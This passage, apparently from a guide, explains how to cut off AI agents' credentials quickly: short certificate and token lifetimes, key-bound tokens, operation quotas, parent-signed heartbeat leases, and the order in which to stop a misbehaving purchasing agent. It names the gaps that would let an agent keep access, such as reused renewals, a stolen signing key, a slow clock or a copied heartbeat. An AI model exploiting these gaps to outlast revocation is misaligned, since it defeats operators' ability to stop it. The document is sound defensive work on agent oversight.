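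The CA/Browser Forum (2026) limits the life of a certificate and the age of the check that its owner controls the domain. The last column shows the sum of the two limits.

| Certificates issued from | Longest lifetime | Oldest permitted domain check | Longest a certificate can outlast that check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
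| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

Under today's rules, someone who sold a domain the day after passing a check could therefore still have a valid certificate for it more than a year later. Half of that time comes from reusing old checks, so shortening certificate lifetimes alone would have solved only part of the problem.

Let's Encrypt is shortening certificate lifetimes faster than the rules require. Its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* gives February 2028 as the date for 45-day certificates, and customers can already choose six-day ones. It advises against renewing by hand and suggests that software renew each certificate about two-thirds of the way through its life.

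Forty-seven days is a sensible limit for a website, but far too long for an agent that can place an order every second.

### Short-lived identities for software

SPIFFE is a standard for giving programs identities, often as certificates, and SPIRE is software that issues them. SPIRE recognises a program by where and how it is running, so nobody has to store a permanent key with it. The certificates typically last an hour, as Deochake notes in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (2026), and revoking one means waiting for it to expire. If the operator removes the purchasing agent's registration at 09:00, the agent can use its last certificate until 10:00 at the latest.

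This approach also works on credentials that the operator has forgotten. For example, the firm might take 45 days to find the hourly job that ordered cheap parts with its own API key. If the job had instead used five-minute tokens that the issuer renewed only while the purchasing agent was registered, it would have failed at 10:00 on the first day.

A five-minute token does little to protect the firm, though, if the issuer renews it without checking that the agent still has permission. Suppose the agent exchanges a permanent API key for a new token every five minutes, and the issuer checks only that the key is genuine. The agent can keep getting tokens until somebody deletes the key. A refresh token creates the same problem if the issuer doesn't check the agent's permission. In both cases, the short lifetime only limits what a thief can do with a stolen token.

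At each renewal, the issuer should therefore check the agent's current registration and permissions. South warns against leaving the agent with more permission than it needs when a token is refreshed. One way to prevent this is to tie renewal to the task. If the purchasing agent has a morning's work to do, the issuer can renew its tokens until noon and then require a person to approve more time.

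### Tokens that need a key

Most tokens work for anyone who has a copy. Subramanian and Sengupta propose binding each token to a private key that belongs to a single agent. When the agent presents its token, the service sends back a random string for the agent to sign, then checks the signature against the agent's public key. A thief who has only the token can't produce the signature. Subramanian and Sengupta keep the private key in a separate module that the AI model can't read, so a malicious email can't trick the model into revealing it.

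Binding a token to a key doesn't stop a misbehaving agent, because the agent can still have its requests signed. But as with AP2's mandates, an operator who controls the signing can switch it off, and the agent will then fail its next challenge. If the service sends a challenge only at the start of a one-hour session, the agent may keep its access for the rest of the hour.

### Permissions that run out with use

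An agent that makes 100 requests a second can make 30,000 before a five-minute token expires, so South recommends limiting the number of operations as well as the token's lifetime. Subramanian and Sengupta's tokens can include such a quota. If the purchasing agent's token allows 20 orders and the agent goes wrong after five, it can place at most 15 more, however fast it works.

Someone has to count the orders an agent places against its quota. If ten gateways each allow 20 orders without sharing their counts, the agent can place 200. The firm could instead limit each gateway to two orders, but the agent might then use up its allowance at one gateway while it still had orders left at others. A shared counter avoids both problems but requires an extra message for each order. Quotas also need an expiry time, because an agent that has used only five of its orders could otherwise place the rest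 months later.

A firm can also issue permissions one stage at a time. In Subramanian and Sengupta's travel example, the flight and hotel agents first receive tokens that only let them hold seats and rooms. Once the traveller approves the plan, the coordinating agent revokes those tokens and issues new booking tokens that specify exact amounts. If the traveller cancels during planning, only the holds need to be released, because nothing has been purchased.

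### Heartbeats from a parent agent

Deochake, who works for the security company SentinelOne, proposed a much shorter lease in May 2026. The design is for a parent agent that delegates work to child agents. The parent regularly signs a short message called a heartbeat, and a child can act only if it has a recent one:

1. The parent creates a credential for each child, which ties the child to the parent's heartbeat key.
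2. Every 10 seconds, the parent signs the number of the current 10-second period and sends this heartbeat to its children.
3. When a child makes a request, the verifier sends it a random challenge. The child signs the challenge together with its latest heartbeat.
4. The verifier checks both signatures, confirms that the child belongs to this parent, and uses its own clock to check the heartbeat's age.

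The verifier needs only a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it doesn't have to contact anyone when a request arrives. If the operator shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop and the children soon lose their access, even if they keep running and nobody can reach them.

Deochake proves that the longest time a child can keep its access, *W*, satisfies

*W* ≤ *F* + *H* + *E*,

where *F* is the oldest heartbeat the verifier accepts, *H* is the interval between heartbeats and *E* is the largest clock error. With the recommended 10-second interval and a 30-second freshness window, the limit is 40 seconds plus any clock error.

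Suppose the parent signs a heartbeat at 09:00:00 and the operator stops the parent immediately afterwards. The verifier accepts that heartbeat during the 10-second period in which it was signed and the next three, so the child's access ends at 09:00:40. If the operator stops the parent at 09:00:09, access still ends at 09:00:40, 31 seconds later. If the stop comes at a random moment, access continues for 35 seconds on average. In Deochake's test with these settings, the longest access after a stop lasted 39.2 seconds.

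Another test used 49 agents on four levels: a root agent, 3 coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. When Deochake stopped the root agent, the other 48 all lost access within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit for that test's settings. In a smaller test with three levels, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second limit. Deochake counts this as a pass, and a short gap between test requests might explain the extra 0.16 seconds.

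Child agents can still make many tool calls before their heartbeats run out. Deochake had five workers, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, call tools continuously and then stopped their parent. With heartbeats, the workers made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. With one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds before the test ended, and the tokens were still valid for nearly an hour. Heartbeats shortened the workers' access without slowing their calls, which they made at about four a second in both cases.

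### How much faster heartbeats are

Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth (3,600 seconds divided by 40). This assumes that OAuth tokens last an hour and that verifiers never check them with the issuer. Against five-minute tokens, the improvement is 7.5-fold. A service that checks with the issuer on every request could reject a revoked agent sooner than heartbeats would, as long as the issuer is reachable and its records are current. Microsoft's revocation signals took 10 to 40 seconds in most of ERNW's tests with SharePoint and Teams, about the same as heartbeats.

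The main advantage of heartbeats is that the time limit holds even when the network fails. A verifier that loses contact with the issuer may never receive a revocation signal, but it can still tell that a heartbeat is too old. But the limit depends on the verifier's clock. In Deochake's test, a clock that was 30 seconds slow extended the children's access to 70 seconds.

Someone who steals the parent's signing key can produce fresh heartbeats indefinitely, even after the parent is shut down. The operator then has to tell every verifier to stop accepting the parent's public key, which is the propagation problem heartbeats are meant to avoid. Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware that doesn't let software copy it. The operator also needs to be able to switch off that hardware, because a misbehaving parent that is still running can continue to use it to sign heartbeats.

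Stopping a single child is less certain than stopping all of them. To exclude one child, the parent in Deochake's design stops sending it heartbeats. But every child receives the same heartbeat, so the excluded child could use a copy from another.

Deochake ran the tests on one computer or in simulated networks, and the design works only with services that add the heartbeat check. A firm could add the check to its own tools now, but its suppliers would have to agree to add it to their services.

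### What short lifetimes cost

If 10,000 agents use five-minute tokens and renew them at steady intervals, the issuer handles

10,000 / 300 ≈ 33 renewals a second.

That is a modest load. Deochake's server completed more than 18,000 full heartbeat authentications a second on one machine, and renewing a token involves similar work. The bigger drawback is that every agent depends on the issuer being available.

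| Token lifetime | Renewals a second for 10,000 agents | Longest access after renewal stops | Outage that stops every agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.8 | 1 hour | Longer than 1 hour |
| 5 minutes | 33 | 5 minutes | Longer than 5 minutes |
| 1 minute | 167 | 1 minute | Longer than 1 minute |
| 10 seconds | 1,000 | 10 seconds | Longer than 10 seconds |

The last two columns match because a verifier sees an expired token whether an agent's operator has stopped renewing its credential or the issuer is down. The firm therefore can't shorten access for misbehaving agents without also making the others less able to keep working through an outage.

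Renewing tokens early keeps agents running through short outages. If agents renew every 200 seconds, two-thirds of the way through a five-minute token's life, an outage of up to 100 seconds stops none of them, and one of 200 seconds stops about half. But the issuer must handle 50 renewals a second, and a revoked agent keeps its access for an average of 200 seconds instead of 150, though the maximum is still five minutes.

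Whether five-minute tokens are worth it depends on how often the firm revokes agents and how much harm those agents could do. Suppose the issuer has one 20-minute outage a year, the firm revokes 100 agents a year, and agents renew only when their tokens expire.

| | One-hour tokens | Five-minute tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average work lost per agent in the outage | 3.3 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Work lost by all 10,000 agents | About 560 hours | About 2,920 hours |
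| Average access after each revocation | 30 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Access after all 100 revocations | 50 hours | About 4 hours |

The shorter tokens cause about 2,360 more hours of lost work and prevent about 46 hours of unwanted access. They are the better choice if an hour of unwanted access does more than about 50 times as much harm as an hour of lost work. That could easily be true for an agent that can pay suppliers or delete records, but one-hour tokens are probably better for one that writes weekly summaries. The firm can set different lifetimes for different agents, and for different tasks done by the same agent. The purchasing agent could read stock levels with a one-hour token and place orders with a five-minute one.

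Running several issuers makes an outage less likely, but an order to stop renewing credentials then has to reach all of them. This is still much easier than reaching every verifier, because there are fewer issuers and the firm controls them.

Heartbeats spread the risk in another way. Each parent signs for its own children, so a parent's failure stops only the agents below it. But with Deochake's recommended settings, those agents stop after at most 40 seconds without a new heartbeat. In a simulation where one heartbeat in ten was lost, verifiers refused 0.15% of legitimate requests, and sending each heartbeat by two routes reduced this to 0.01%. A parent can also sign heartbeats in advance to cover a planned disconnection, but children that have five minutes' worth could keep using them after the operator stops the parent.

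### What to stop first

At 09:00, the operator should begin with whatever can produce new credentials, because each renewal restarts the clock. Let's Encrypt did this in 2020, when its staff stopped issuing certificates two minutes after confirming the fault and dealt with the existing ones afterwards. For the purchasing agent, the order would be:

1. **Stop issuing and renewing.** Disable the agent's registration, revoke its refresh tokens, and switch off any heartbeats or signing done on its behalf. If the agent can exchange a permanent key for new tokens, disable that key now as well.
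2. **Stop the agent's program.** This limits what the agent can do with tokens that still work.
3. **Remove what doesn't expire.** Delete the remaining API keys and scheduled jobs, close the cards, and cancel payment mandates and subscriptions, starting with those that could do the most harm.
4. **Wait for the last token to expire.** Keep renewal switched off until then. If a token lasts longer than the firm can accept, revoke it directly or block the agent at a gateway.

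Suppose an operator starts work at 09:00 and needs one minute to stop renewal and 20 minutes to remove everything that doesn't expire. If they stop renewal first, the agent's last five-minute token expires by 09:06. If they stop it last, the agent can renew until 09:21 and keep its access until 09:26. Stopping renewal first delays each of the other removals by only one minute.

That minute may matter if the agent is spending money with a stored card. The operator should then close the card before stopping the renewals, or ask a colleague to close it at the same time.
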